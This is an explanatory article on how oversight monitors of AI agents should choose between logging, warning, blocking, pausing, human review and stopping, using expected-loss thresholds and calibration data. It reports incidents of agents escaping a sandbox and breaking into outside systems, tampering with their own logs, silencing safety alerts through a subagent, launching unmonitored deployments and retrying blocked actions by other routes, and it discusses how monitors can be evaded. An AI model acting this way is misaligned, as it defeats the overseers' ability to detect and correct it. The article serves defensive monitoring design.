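# Graduated responses for AI oversight monitors: when to log, block, pause or call a human

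## What is a graduated response to a monitor's flag?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages, often for hours without a person checking each step. An oversight monitor watches the agent and raises a flag when an action or session may be a violation, meaning something harmful or unauthorised. The monitor can be a list of rules, a small classifier, another AI model or a chain of these. A graduated response is a set of possible reactions to a flag, ordered by how much they interrupt the agent, from writing a log entry to ending the session. The choice depends on how serious the suspected violation would be and how likely the flag is to be correct.

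A coding agent that works on a company's software might draw three flags in a week. On Monday, while fixing a date-formatting bug, it opens a file of unrelated meeting notes. On Wednesday, a user asks it to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in a code repository). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. On Friday, the agent is running in a sandbox, a test environment with no internet access, and the network records suggest that it has reached an outside server.

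The branch deletion and the escape both resemble real incidents. The branch case comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the check that its coding agent runs before acting. Anthropic adapted the case from its internal incident log. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models, while being tested for hacking skill, got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

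Suppose the company only logs. For the meeting notes that is about right. For the branches it is poor, since the log tells colleagues who deleted their work after the work has gone. For the escape, everything depends on how soon somebody reads the log. OpenAI later replayed the July incident with new monitors running, and according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Those 30 hours are worth nothing if the alert sits in a file. (The result is OpenAI's own reconstruction. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the July evaluations, as Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* points out, so the incident itself was not a case of a flag that nobody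 read.)

A different OpenAI case comes closer to that. A researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, and the agent stretched the instruction to cover automatic safety alerts. Its subagent, a second agent working under its orders, emptied the recipient lists for those alerts. The monitor kept recording findings but no human heard of them, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reported, so the agent had in effect turned an alerting monitor into one that only logs.

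If the company halted the agent at every flag, even a low error rate could end many long sessions by mistake. Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions in its employees' traffic. If each such error ended the session, and the errors were independent, a session of 200 legitimate actions would have about a 55% chance of ending by mistake. A monitor like that would drive people to use the Claude Code setting that skips permission checks altogether. Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that "indiscriminate blocking destroys agent utility and indiscriminate allowance destroys agent safety".

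### The terms

Severity (H) is the harm to expect if the suspicion is right and nobody intervenes. Confidence (p) is the probability, given the evidence, that the suspicion is right. Both describe a single flag, while error rates describe the whole monitor and are calculated from counts of four possible outcomes.

| | The act was a violation | The act was legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises a flag | Correct flag | False alarm |
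| The monitor raises no flag | Miss | Correct silence |

Recall is the share of real violations (the left-hand column) that the monitor flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions (the right-hand column) that it flags. Precision is the share of all flags (the top row) that are real violations. The base rate is the share of everything the monitor examines that is a real violation.

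The base rate of violations affects how reliable a flag is more than people tend to expect. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are violations, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 violations and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate actions, so its precision is 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. A reviewer who knows only that this monitor raised a flag should put the probability that the action is a violation at about 8%. If the system halted on every flag, about eleven out of twelve halts would stop a legitimate action.

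### The responses, from least to most interruption

Logging records the event and lets the agent continue. It prevents nothing by itself, and it doesn't change the agent's work, so there is nothing to undo. It provides evidence for later, including patterns that no single event reveals, but it requires storage and someone's time to read the logs. *Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable rules for agents, includes this review in the rules. In its banking example, the operator keeps the logged fields for 90 days and reviews the detectors every 14 days. The log also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their own activity records.

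An automated second look sends the flagged case to a slower, more careful monitor. This keeps false alarms from reaching the agent or the staff, but it takes some extra computing and, if the action has to wait, causes some delay. The check itself doesn't change the agent's work. The danger is that the second monitor clears a real violation. If the action then runs, correcting the verdict later won't restore the previous state.

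A warning is a message to the agent. Anthropic uses one when a web page or file appears to contain planted instructions. The agent still gets the content, with a note to treat it as suspect and follow the user's request. Warnings are suited to agents that make mistakes or are overeager. They should be much less effective against an agent that is pursuing some other aim. They also reveal to that agent what the monitor has noticed, and it will still know this if the warning is later withdrawn.

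*RATION* (2026), a risk-based access-control system for agents, uses a response halfway between warning and blocking. When an agent exceeds a soft limit, such as the number of calls to a tool, the system holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit to 1.5 times its previous value to avoid interrupting the agent too often. After three such interventions, the limit is nearly 3.4 times its original value. This helps an agent with a large task, but an agent that ignores the reminders also gets a higher limit each time.

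Blocking refuses one action and leaves the agent free to try something else. A mistaken block usually leads to just one retry, and the user can reverse it by permitting the action. The weakness of blocking is that the agent can retry. In one case, an OpenAI agent was denied access to Australia's Medicare website by one route and tried another. Arora argued in The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat that sequence as a red flag. Anthropic takes the opposite approach to retries from *RATION*. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, its system stops the agent and turns to the human.

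A pause suspends the whole session or job until someone decides whether it may resume. It prevents whatever the agent would have done next, including things no monitor foresaw. It also delays the work and can leave a task half done, which matters more for a database migration than for an essay. The pause is easy to lift if the software has saved the agent's state. A pause also has to suspend anything the agent has started elsewhere. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI saw several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Pauses can also apply to jobs far larger than a coding session. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, misalignment flags feed into decisions on whether to continue, modify or pause an entire training run.

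In human review, a person examines the flagged action and decides what happens next. The reviewer can correct the monitor when it is too strict or too lenient, and can ask the user what she meant. But review takes up people's attention. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A reviewer can later reverse a block or a pause, but she can't undo the damage if she wrongly approves an action that destroys something.

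Stopping permanently ends the session or job. It prevents any further actions in that session and discards the agent's working context and unfinished work, after which the agent can only start over. Anthropic's Claude Code ends the process after repeated denials when it runs without a user interface, because there is nobody to ask.

None of the seven repairs harm that has already happened. An operator needs backups or some compensating action for that, and Tallam notes that some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensating action.

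### Pausing is not reviewing

The order above is slightly artificial because human review interrupts a person but need not interrupt the agent. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI found a way onto the internet through a misconfigured name-lookup service. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a human began to look three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI paused its frontier training only afterwards. The pause can also come first. NDTV Profit reported that some critical alerts at OpenAI automatically pause the affected job during the investigation.

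Letting the agent continue during a review avoids an unnecessary interruption if the flag is false, but it gives the agent time to do more damage if the flag is correct. Whether to pause therefore depends on how much harm the agent could do before the review ends.

Many products combine pausing the agent with calling a human. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of security designs, counts 15 production systems that ask a human for approval at run time. In the survey's classification, run-time approval is the only category of design that pauses the agent for a human decision.

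### Before the act or alongside it

The available responses also depend on when the monitor checks an action. A pre-action check must approve an action before it runs. The Indian Express recounts a simple version described by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI model reviews each proposed action, and if it judges the action potentially harmful, the system pauses the evaluation and calls a human. An asynchronous monitor examines actions while or after they run, without delaying them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered asynchronous system that OpenAI runs, meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates.

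Only a pre-action check can block the act that it flags. By the time an asynchronous monitor raises its flag, the branches may be gone, and the remaining responses (log, review, pause or stop) can only limit what the agent does next. But an asynchronous monitor can take longer and read a long stretch of work at once, without making the agent wait. According to Tallam, most existing systems intervene just before a tool call takes effect, when a monitor has less information about what the agent meant to do.

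### A vocabulary still in flux

Other authors divide up the responses differently. Tallam, who works at the software company Kamiwaza, lists six "interruption primitives":

- pause: suspend the agent until a condition resolves
- escalate: hand the decision to a higher authority, often a human, while the agent waits
- narrow: let the agent continue with fewer permissions
- modify: rewrite the proposed action before it runs
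- defer: wait for a stated condition, with a deadline
- rollback: return to an earlier checkpoint and compensate for what has happened since

The list omits logging because this architecture keeps an audit record of every decision. It also omits blocking, which Tallam treats as an indefinite pause. Narrowing and modifying are useful additions to the seven responses above because both let legitimate work continue in a safer form. Tallam argues that the six cover every intervention needed to govern such agents, but offers this as a structural argument rather than a proof, and has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

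The same word can also mean different things. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026), a design for auditing what flows into and out of an agent, has four responses: allow, rewrite and continue, defer to human, and block. "Defer" there means calling a person, while in Tallam's list it means waiting for a condition, with no person needed. Comparing two products therefore requires checking what each response does to the running agent, as well as what it is called.

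### Why severity and confidence must stay apart

The monitor in *HARDE* (2026), a system for detecting risky agent behaviour at run time, returns a decision to allow or block, a short written reason, and a single suspicion score from 0 (clearly appropriate) to 100 (clearly concerning or deceptive). A score of 50 on such a scale could mean that the agent has clearly done something minor, such as reformatting a file nobody asked it to touch. It could also mean that there is faint evidence of something catastrophic, such as the agent leaving its sandbox with somebody's credentials. Only the written reason distinguishes the two cases. The possible catastrophe needs urgent investigation, but the minor case needs none, because what happened is already known and little is at stake.

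It also takes different measures to change confidence and severity. More evidence changes only confidence, while backing up the branches lowers the harm of a wrong deletion without affecting how likely the deletion is to be wrong.

*Token-Flow Firewall* keeps more of this information. Its auditor outputs separate numbers for risk, uncertainty and impact. In the reported configuration, the small first-stage auditor can block by itself only when risk is at least 0.75 and uncertainty is at most 0.30. A language model produces these numbers, so they may not reflect separate judgements. The banking example in *Policy Cards* gets a similar effect with plain rules, using the size of a payment as a proxy for severity. It escalates any payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more, and any payment of 1,000 or more to a first-time payee, even when the risk score is low.

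With the two quantities separate, the three flags fall into different cells. The responses below are plausible ones, not a standard.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity | Log. (The stray file read.) | Warn the agent, or block the one action and give the reason. (The file it reformatted unasked.) |
| High severity | Hold the action for a second look; if doubt remains, block it and ask the user. Pause if the danger lies in what comes next. (The branch deletion.) | Pause at once and call a human; stop if the human confirms it. (The probable escape.) |

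The monitor blocks the branch deletion even though the user may well have wanted it, because asking her takes a minute and restoring a colleague's work may be impossible. Each placement can change with the circumstances. If the server keeps deleted branches for a month, the deletion moves up a row. If the stray file holds passwords and the agent has just failed to log in somewhere, the file read moves down a row and to the right. Anthropic lists searching configuration files for other credentials after a failed login among the actions its check should block.

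## How should severity and confidence together choose the response?

A two-by-two table sorts flags into cells but leaves the boundaries between them vague. To decide how likely a wrong branch deletion must be before the system should pause the agent, an operator can compare the expected loss of each response, which is its average loss over many similar flags.

### The rule, with an invented example

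Suppose that response $a$ leaves a share $m_a$ of the harm in place and costs $c_a$ in interruption. Logging prevents nothing, so its $m$ is 1. If the suspicion is right, which has probability $p$, the remaining harm is $H m_a$. If the suspicion is wrong there is no harm, and the operator pays for the interruption either way. The expected loss is therefore

$$L_a = p\,H\,m_a + c_a .$$

A stronger response $b$ leaves less harm but interrupts more. It has the lower expected loss when

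$$p > \frac{c_b - c_a}{H\,(m_a - m_b)} .$$

The numerator is the extra interruption, and the denominator is the extra harm that $b$ prevents if the suspicion is right. The confidence needed is inversely proportional to severity, so if the harm is ten times as large, a tenth of the confidence is enough.

The numbers in this table are invented. One unit of loss could be a minute of an engineer's time. The last four columns give the confidence above which each response beats the one in the previous row.

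| Response | Harm left (m) | Cost (c) | Threshold | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| Second look in the background | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.25/H | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| Pause with human review | 0.1 | 5 | 9/H | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Stop | 0.02 | 50 | 562.5/H | never | never | 56% |

"Never" means the threshold would be above 100%. For a flag with 2% confidence and H = 1,000, the expected loss is 20 for logging, 12.5 for the second look, 7 for pausing and 50.4 for stopping, so the operator should pause the session even though it is almost certainly harmless. If H = 10, the expected loss is 0.2 for logging and just over 5 for pausing, so the operator should log the flag.

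This way of deciding is much older than AI agents. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) argues that it is sometimes best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that some options should never be used, because another option is at least as good whatever the truth is.

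For a ladder of responses the test is stricter, because the thresholds have to rise from each response to the next. Suppose the operator adds a warning that costs 3 and leaves half the harm. Neither the second look nor the pause is better than the warning in every case. But the warning beats the second look only above 25/H, and the pause already beats the warning above 5/H, so the warning is never the best choice and the operator can drop it.

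The example counts the same cost for an interruption whether the flag is correct or mistaken. Elkan's framework allows a separate cost for each combination of decision and truth. For two options, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the resulting threshold as $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a miss. If interrupting a real violation costs nothing, mainly the high thresholds in the example change. At H = 1,000, the threshold for stopping drops from 56% to 36%, while the threshold for pausing stays at about 0.9%. At H = 10, the threshold for pausing drops from 90% to 47%. The right thresholds probably lie between these values, since a session that contains a violation usually contains useful work as well.

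Whichever version an operator uses, all the costs need to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan illustrates the mistake with a widely used credit dataset whose cost matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. The bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases, but the matrix counts the missed profit from the good customer as a loss and measures the other cells from a different baseline. An operator makes the same mistake by counting an hour of lost agent work against pausing and then counting that hour again as time saved by logging.

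### A pause buys information

The rule above depends only on the product of $p$ and $H$, so a certain violation with a harm of 20 and a 2% suspicion of a harm of 1,000 both lead to a pause. Only the second needs investigating. The rule does not account for this difference because it gives the pause a fixed $m$, whereas much of a pause's value comes from what someone finds out during it.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for declining. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above $1-c$, answers "no" if it is below $c$, and declines in between. With $c = 0.2$, a monitor would allow an action if the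 probability that it is harmful is below 20%, block it if the probability is above 80%, and ask a person in between.

To choose a response, the monitor must place each case on the correct side of each threshold. It doesn't need exact probabilities, since scores of 88% and 96% lead to the same refusal. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) criticises Chow's rule for treating both kinds of error alike, which matters a lot for oversight. With the invented costs and H = 1,000, the band in which a human should decide runs from 0.9% to 56%.

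A system can also decline to decide for different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which resemble both classes, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Novel cases are more troublesome for a monitor. When an agent uses an unfamiliar tool, the monitor may give a low score only because its training data contained no misuse of that tool.

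Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining and does not model what happens afterwards. Research on "learning to defer" also models the person who takes over. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the loss from deferring depends on the case and on whether the expert gets it right, and it can include a penalty for asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the resulting rule that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is larger than this penalty.

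*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a choice of what to show the expert, because the same information can correct one person's mistake and be useless to another. For the branch deletion, a security engineer might need the command history, while the monitor only needs to ask the user whether she meant the shared server.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold that includes the expert's reliability. The setting is a small "junior" model that can hand its task to a stronger "senior" one. When the junior has finished its work, it should hand over if its probability of being right is below

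$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the senior is right, $\gamma$ is the cost of handing over and $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer. If the senior is right 95% of the time, handing over costs 5 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 90%. If the senior is right only 70% of the time, it falls to 65%. A pause for human review is worth much less if the reviewer is often wrong.

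Earlier in the task, waiting can help because the next step may settle the question anyway. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, where being able to decide later is valuable even though the expected price doesn't change. Waiting is riskier in oversight. Shaikh's junior model only produces an answer, so waiting just uses a little computing, but an agent that keeps running while a monitor gathers evidence can delete things. The value of waiting is also still theoretical. Shaikh's first test, on a pair of small coding models, confirmed two of three predictions but used a constant threshold, which doesn't take advantage of waiting.

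### When the confidence is wrong

The calculation works only if $p$ is a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a cost-based threshold requires calibrated estimates, not just scores that rank cases. A monitor is calibrated if about 80% of the flags to which it gives 80% turn out to be real violations.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case of what goes wrong when confidence is poorly calibrated. A team lets a code-reviewing agent block changes automatically whenever its confidence exceeds 85%. A month later, the team finds that the predictions the agent made with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time, and that it has blocked dozens of legitimate changes. In the example with H = 1,000, the same error would lead the operator to stop sessions that it should only have paused.

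Good calibration isn't sufficient either. A monitor that gives every flag 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its flags are real, but its scores don't help the operator choose which flags to act on. That requires discrimination, the ability to give real flags higher confidence than false ones. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on a customer-service benchmark but not on a general-assistant one, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers asked agents how confident they were in their own work, whereas monitors judge the work of others, so the results apply to monitors only by analogy.

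Guard models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, provide more direct evidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found many of them overconfident, including three versions of Llama Guard. Standard corrections helped only partly. On adversarial prompts, Llama Guard's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 69.3%, and the best of three corrections reduced it to 58.7%. The same correction made a different guard model worse. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to test a correction on one's own monitor before relying on it.

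High severity makes the problem harder because the thresholds move to very low probabilities. At H = 1,000, the operator has to distinguish a 0.1% chance of a violation from a 1% chance. To check a score of 0.9%, someone has to label about 1,000 flags with that score, of which only about nine will be real violations if the score is right. Few operators have that much data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine from the software firm Kyvvu. Kyvvu treats the engine's scores as indicators of severity instead of calibrated probabilities, because calibrating them would take more operational data than exists yet.

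When a classifier's probabilities are too extreme but still rank cases correctly, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation. The researchers put a price on an undetected error, calculated the cost of human review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and chose the threshold on a held-out set of labelled cases.

*LEASH* (2026), a system that hands difficult computer tasks to a stronger model, sets its threshold from a budget instead. The operator picks the share of tasks to escalate, and the system calculates the threshold from the highest score in each of a set of reference tasks. It uses the highest score because a single high-scoring step is enough to trigger a handover. A threshold based on individual steps would typically escalate more tasks than planned. A budget is easy to staff, but it doesn't account for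 severity. The target share stays the same even if twice as many dangerous flags arrive one week.

An operator should put the thresholds in ordinary code, outside the model, rather than let the model choose the response itself. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the confidence at which language models hand a decision to a human, and found that it differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), agents received fabricated evidence about questions that nobody could answer, and their stated probabilities moved by 3 points while their decisions moved by 48. The operator should therefore audit what the whole system does as well as the confidence it reports.

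### When the severity is wrong

Many monitors get $H$ from the same model that raised the flag, but judging severity is difficult for models too. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared small language models with human raters on a danger scale from 0 to 3. The better model's agreement with the raters was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A typical mistake was to rate a safe refusal as dangerous because it mentioned the risk. Larger models may well do better.

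When one model estimates both confidence and severity, its errors also multiply. If an alarming file name leads the model to overstate both threefold, the expected harm is nine times too high. In the example, a flag that the operator should log, with an expected harm of 1.1, would instead score 9.9 and lead to a pause.

Severity bands avoid much of this. People who know the business assign each type of action to a band in advance, so the monitor only has to estimate confidence. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a risk framework aimed at finance, takes a similar approach. The head of the business line gives each agent an impact score from 1 (it only looks things up) to 10 (it can write directly to a trading system), and the chief risk officer countersigns it. This score is too coarse for choosing a response because it describes the whole agent, and the same agent can rename a file and drop a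 database. Bands for types of action would be better, with a rule for moving a case to a higher band when the circumstances are unusual.

### Does the response actually work?

The share of harm left, $m$, is as uncertain as the other inputs, and it changes with time. If harm builds up evenly over an hour and somebody pauses the agent after 30 minutes, at least half the harm remains, and the confidence needed to prefer pausing to logging rises from 5.6/H to 10/H or more. Oddly, the rule makes a slower pause harder to justify. If the harm is fast and irreversible, the operator should hold the action before it runs.

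An intervention may not help even when it is prompt. *Learn then Bet* (2026) presents a method for learning intervention rules with statistical guarantees on detection and false interventions, but the guarantees don't cover how an intervention affects the rest of the run. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), an agent based on Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on a question-answering benchmark when left alone and 54% when a trained critic interrupted it at the best threshold. A simple rule performed about as well as the critic when it interrupted equally often, which suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the drop.

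*RESCUE* (2026) found something similar for monitors of robots. When the robots were good at their tasks, no monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening, even when the researchers chose its threshold to minimise cost. With weaker robots, one type of monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests, and the largest gain came where 34% of runs failed.

That pattern fits the formula, under which intervention does more good than harm when $p$ is high enough. Both studies concern ordinary failures, where a miss means one failed attempt. They don't show that a monitor for sabotage is useless, since $H$ would be far larger. But an operator can make the same comparison, with a system that only logs as the baseline.

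### Very large harms

If H is 1,000,000 in the invented example, the threshold for pausing falls to 9 in a million, or about 1 in 111,000. No monitor can distinguish such a low probability from zero, so in practice every flag leads to a pause, and anyone who can imagine a catastrophe behind a flag can justify any interruption.

Stopping legitimate work often does more harm when the stakes are higher, too. In Elkan's card example, refusing a payment gains the bank 20 dollars if it is fraudulent and loses 20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a payment of 1,000 dollars if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%, and one of 10,000 dollars if it is above 2.1%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, however large the payment. Similarly, a company that could lose its data in a database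 migration probably also needs the migration done. But stopping an agent from leaving its sandbox sacrifices little legitimate value, so the threshold there should be very low.

$c$ and $m$ also rise with the number of pauses. The example sets $c$ at 5 for every pause, but a reviewer who gets a thousand a day will be slower and less careful. An operator who calculates the response to each flag separately will miss this increase.

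A quick second check solves much of the problem. Suppose a flag has a confidence of 1 in 10,000 and H is 1,000,000. The expected harm is 100, so the rule favours an immediate pause. Instead, the system holds the action while a second monitor examines it. Suppose this monitor catches 95% of real violations and wrongly confirms 1% of innocent cases, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. If it clears the action, the expected harm falls to about 5, which is below the threshold for pausing. If it confirms the flag, the expected harm rises to about 9,400, and the operator should stop the session. Only about one flag in a hundred now interrupts the agent for more than a moment. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because two monitors built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

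Some designs instead limit the probability of a large loss directly. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) concerns agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. An agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a loss above some limit is small. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 gives an expected loss of only 1, which may be acceptable. But the agent may not proceed if the operator tolerates a loss of that size only once in 2,000 cases. A further calculation determines whether another check is worthwhile.

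Aviation certification uses a similar approach. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it sorts failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and sets a target probability for each class. For catastrophic failures, the target is below one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can use such a table without agreeing on the price of a crash, but they need enough evidence to estimate such small probabilities, and the operators of AI agents lack that evidence.

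### Rules that ignore confidence

Under a fixed prohibition, the system refuses a type of action however innocent it looks, so confidence plays no part in the decision. Anthropic's coding agent has rules of this kind, which the company calls "hard denies".

The expected-loss rule can show where a prohibition makes sense. If one in 100 attempts to switch off monitoring is a real violation and H is 1,000, the average attempt has an expected harm of 10, which is already above the threshold of 9 for a pause. A monitor would need strong evidence of innocence to change the response. If legitimate attempts are rare and the user has another way to achieve the same thing, looking for that evidence is hardly worth the effort.

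Prohibitions also help when an agent can influence the monitor's judgement. In the OpenAI case of the emptied alert lists, a monitor that weighs explanations might have accepted the agent's reading of its instruction, whereas a rule against editing the lists would apply regardless of the explanation.

Banning actions outright works badly when those actions are often legitimate. Coding agents routinely delete files, and a ban on deletion would make them nearly useless. Lists of prohibited actions are also incomplete. Rabanser and colleagues note that rule-based monitors can offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure, while monitors built from AI models share the unreliability of the agents they supervise.

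*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a fixed gate and a conditional one on agents falsely accused of mistakes, measuring how often the agents "confessed" and damaged correct work. The fixed gate held every destructive action until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The conditional gate did this only when the recent transcript looked like a false confession or a failure to recognise evidence. The severity of false confessions fell from 37.6 to 21.6 with the fixed gate and to 17.1 with the conditional one. The conditional gate did better on six of the seven measures, though the differences were mostly small. In this experiment, a system that intervened only on a usable warning signal did at least as well as one that always intervened. The experiment did not test malicious accusers or agents with a reason to hide anything from the gate.

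### Simpler formulas, and what researchers have not settled

Many escalation rules proposed in 2026 join conditions with "or" instead of multiplying probability by harm. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has an agent escalate if its probability of success is below a threshold, or if the action is irreversible or over budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses three triggers: a categorical prohibition, irreversibility and real uncertainty. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), high-risk or low-confidence actions may require human approval.

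These rules are easy to explain and audit, and they work without calibrated probabilities, but they make predictable mistakes. An agent would have to ask a human before sending each routine email, because sending is irreversible. The rules can also be too lenient. If Roitman's threshold is 90%, an agent that is 95% sure of success may take any reversible action within its budget, whether failure would mean a typo or a day without payroll. Roitman's formula also uses "confidence" in a different sense, the agent's chance of succeeding, and an agent can be very likely to succeed at something it should not do.

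*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) escalates its responses as risk persists. Once a conversation's accumulated risk crosses a single threshold, the system first warns the user and asks what she intends, then adds confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model, and ends the session if the risk continues. This gives an honest user several chances to explain herself. It is a poor fit for an agent that could do all its damage in one action, because the first response would still be a warning.

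Rabanser and colleagues list how to choose between a warning, a pause, a rollback and a shutdown as an open research question, along with how to set the thresholds. They suggest that thresholds that adapt to the task's importance, the action's reversibility and the risk accumulated in the session could do better than fixed ones. Importance and reversibility fit into the expected-loss rule through $H$ and $m$. Accumulated risk is harder to include because the rule treats each flag separately, and an agent can do serious harm through a series of actions that each fall below the threshold.

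## How many false alarms does higher recall cost, and how are the rates measured?

A monitor that gives every action a suspicion score has no fixed recall or false-positive rate, because both depend on the threshold for flagging an action. If the operator lowers the threshold, the monitor flags more of the real violations but also more of the legitimate actions.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from a threshold so high that the monitor flags nothing to one so low that it flags everything. A monitor that guesses at random produces a straight diagonal line, since it flags the same share of violations as of legitimate actions. The further a curve rises above that diagonal, the better the monitor distinguishes violations from legitimate actions.

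*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from which four points on such a curve can be calculated. The data are recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that tries to resolve GitHub issues. The researchers reduce each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching, editing and submitting, and build an automaton, a small map of which activities follow which. A simulated monitor then replays each run on this map and flags it when the "cycle rate", a measure of how much the agent is looping, exceeds a threshold. The monitor predicts task failure, such as an agent stuck in an editing loop, rather than detecting misconduct.

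| Cycle-rate threshold | Failing runs flagged (of 337) | Successful runs flagged (of 63) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.917 | 131 | 6 | 38.9% | 10% | 95.6% |
| 0.842 | 220 | 23 | 65.3% | 37% | 90.5% |
| 0.750 | 287 | 45 | 85.2% | 71% | 86.4% |

(The study gives recall and precision. The counts and false-positive rates follow from those figures and from a failure rate of 84.3% in 400 test runs.)

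Further down the table, each additional correct flag comes with more false ones. Going from the first threshold to the second adds 93 correct flags and 6 false ones, while the last step adds only 67 correct flags and 22 false ones.

Cho and colleagues consider the strictest threshold suitable for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, and the loosest suitable for alerting a person. That fits the rule that more disruptive responses need more confidence, but the loosest threshold is a poor alarm. It would alert someone to 332 of the 400 runs, including 45 of the 63 successful ones. Its precision is 86.4%, barely better than the 84.3% from flagging every run. The strictest threshold flags runs late, on average 59% of the way through, compared with 39% for the loosest. The simulation doesn't show whether a reset at that point would have rescued any runs.

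The method did worse on some other datasets. With automatically derived rules, the monitor flagged every run in SWE-smith, a synthetic set of coding tasks. On a retail customer-service benchmark, the runs it flagged included slightly fewer failures than a random selection would have. Cho and colleagues conclude that the rules need tuning for each such dataset.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 for detecting SWE-agent failures from the first quarter of a run and 0.80 from the whole run. They also obtained 0.89 on complete runs from ATBench, a safety benchmark in which about half of the runs are unsafe. Detecting unsafe runs is closer to an oversight monitor's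 task than detecting failures, although an agent trying to evade this method could perform its actions in an ordinary-looking order.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a weak guide to choosing a monitor for rare violations. It averages recall over all false-positive rates, including rates such as 30% and 70% that no operator could tolerate on live traffic. Two monitors can have the same AUROC but very different recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

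### Why most flags are false when violations are rare

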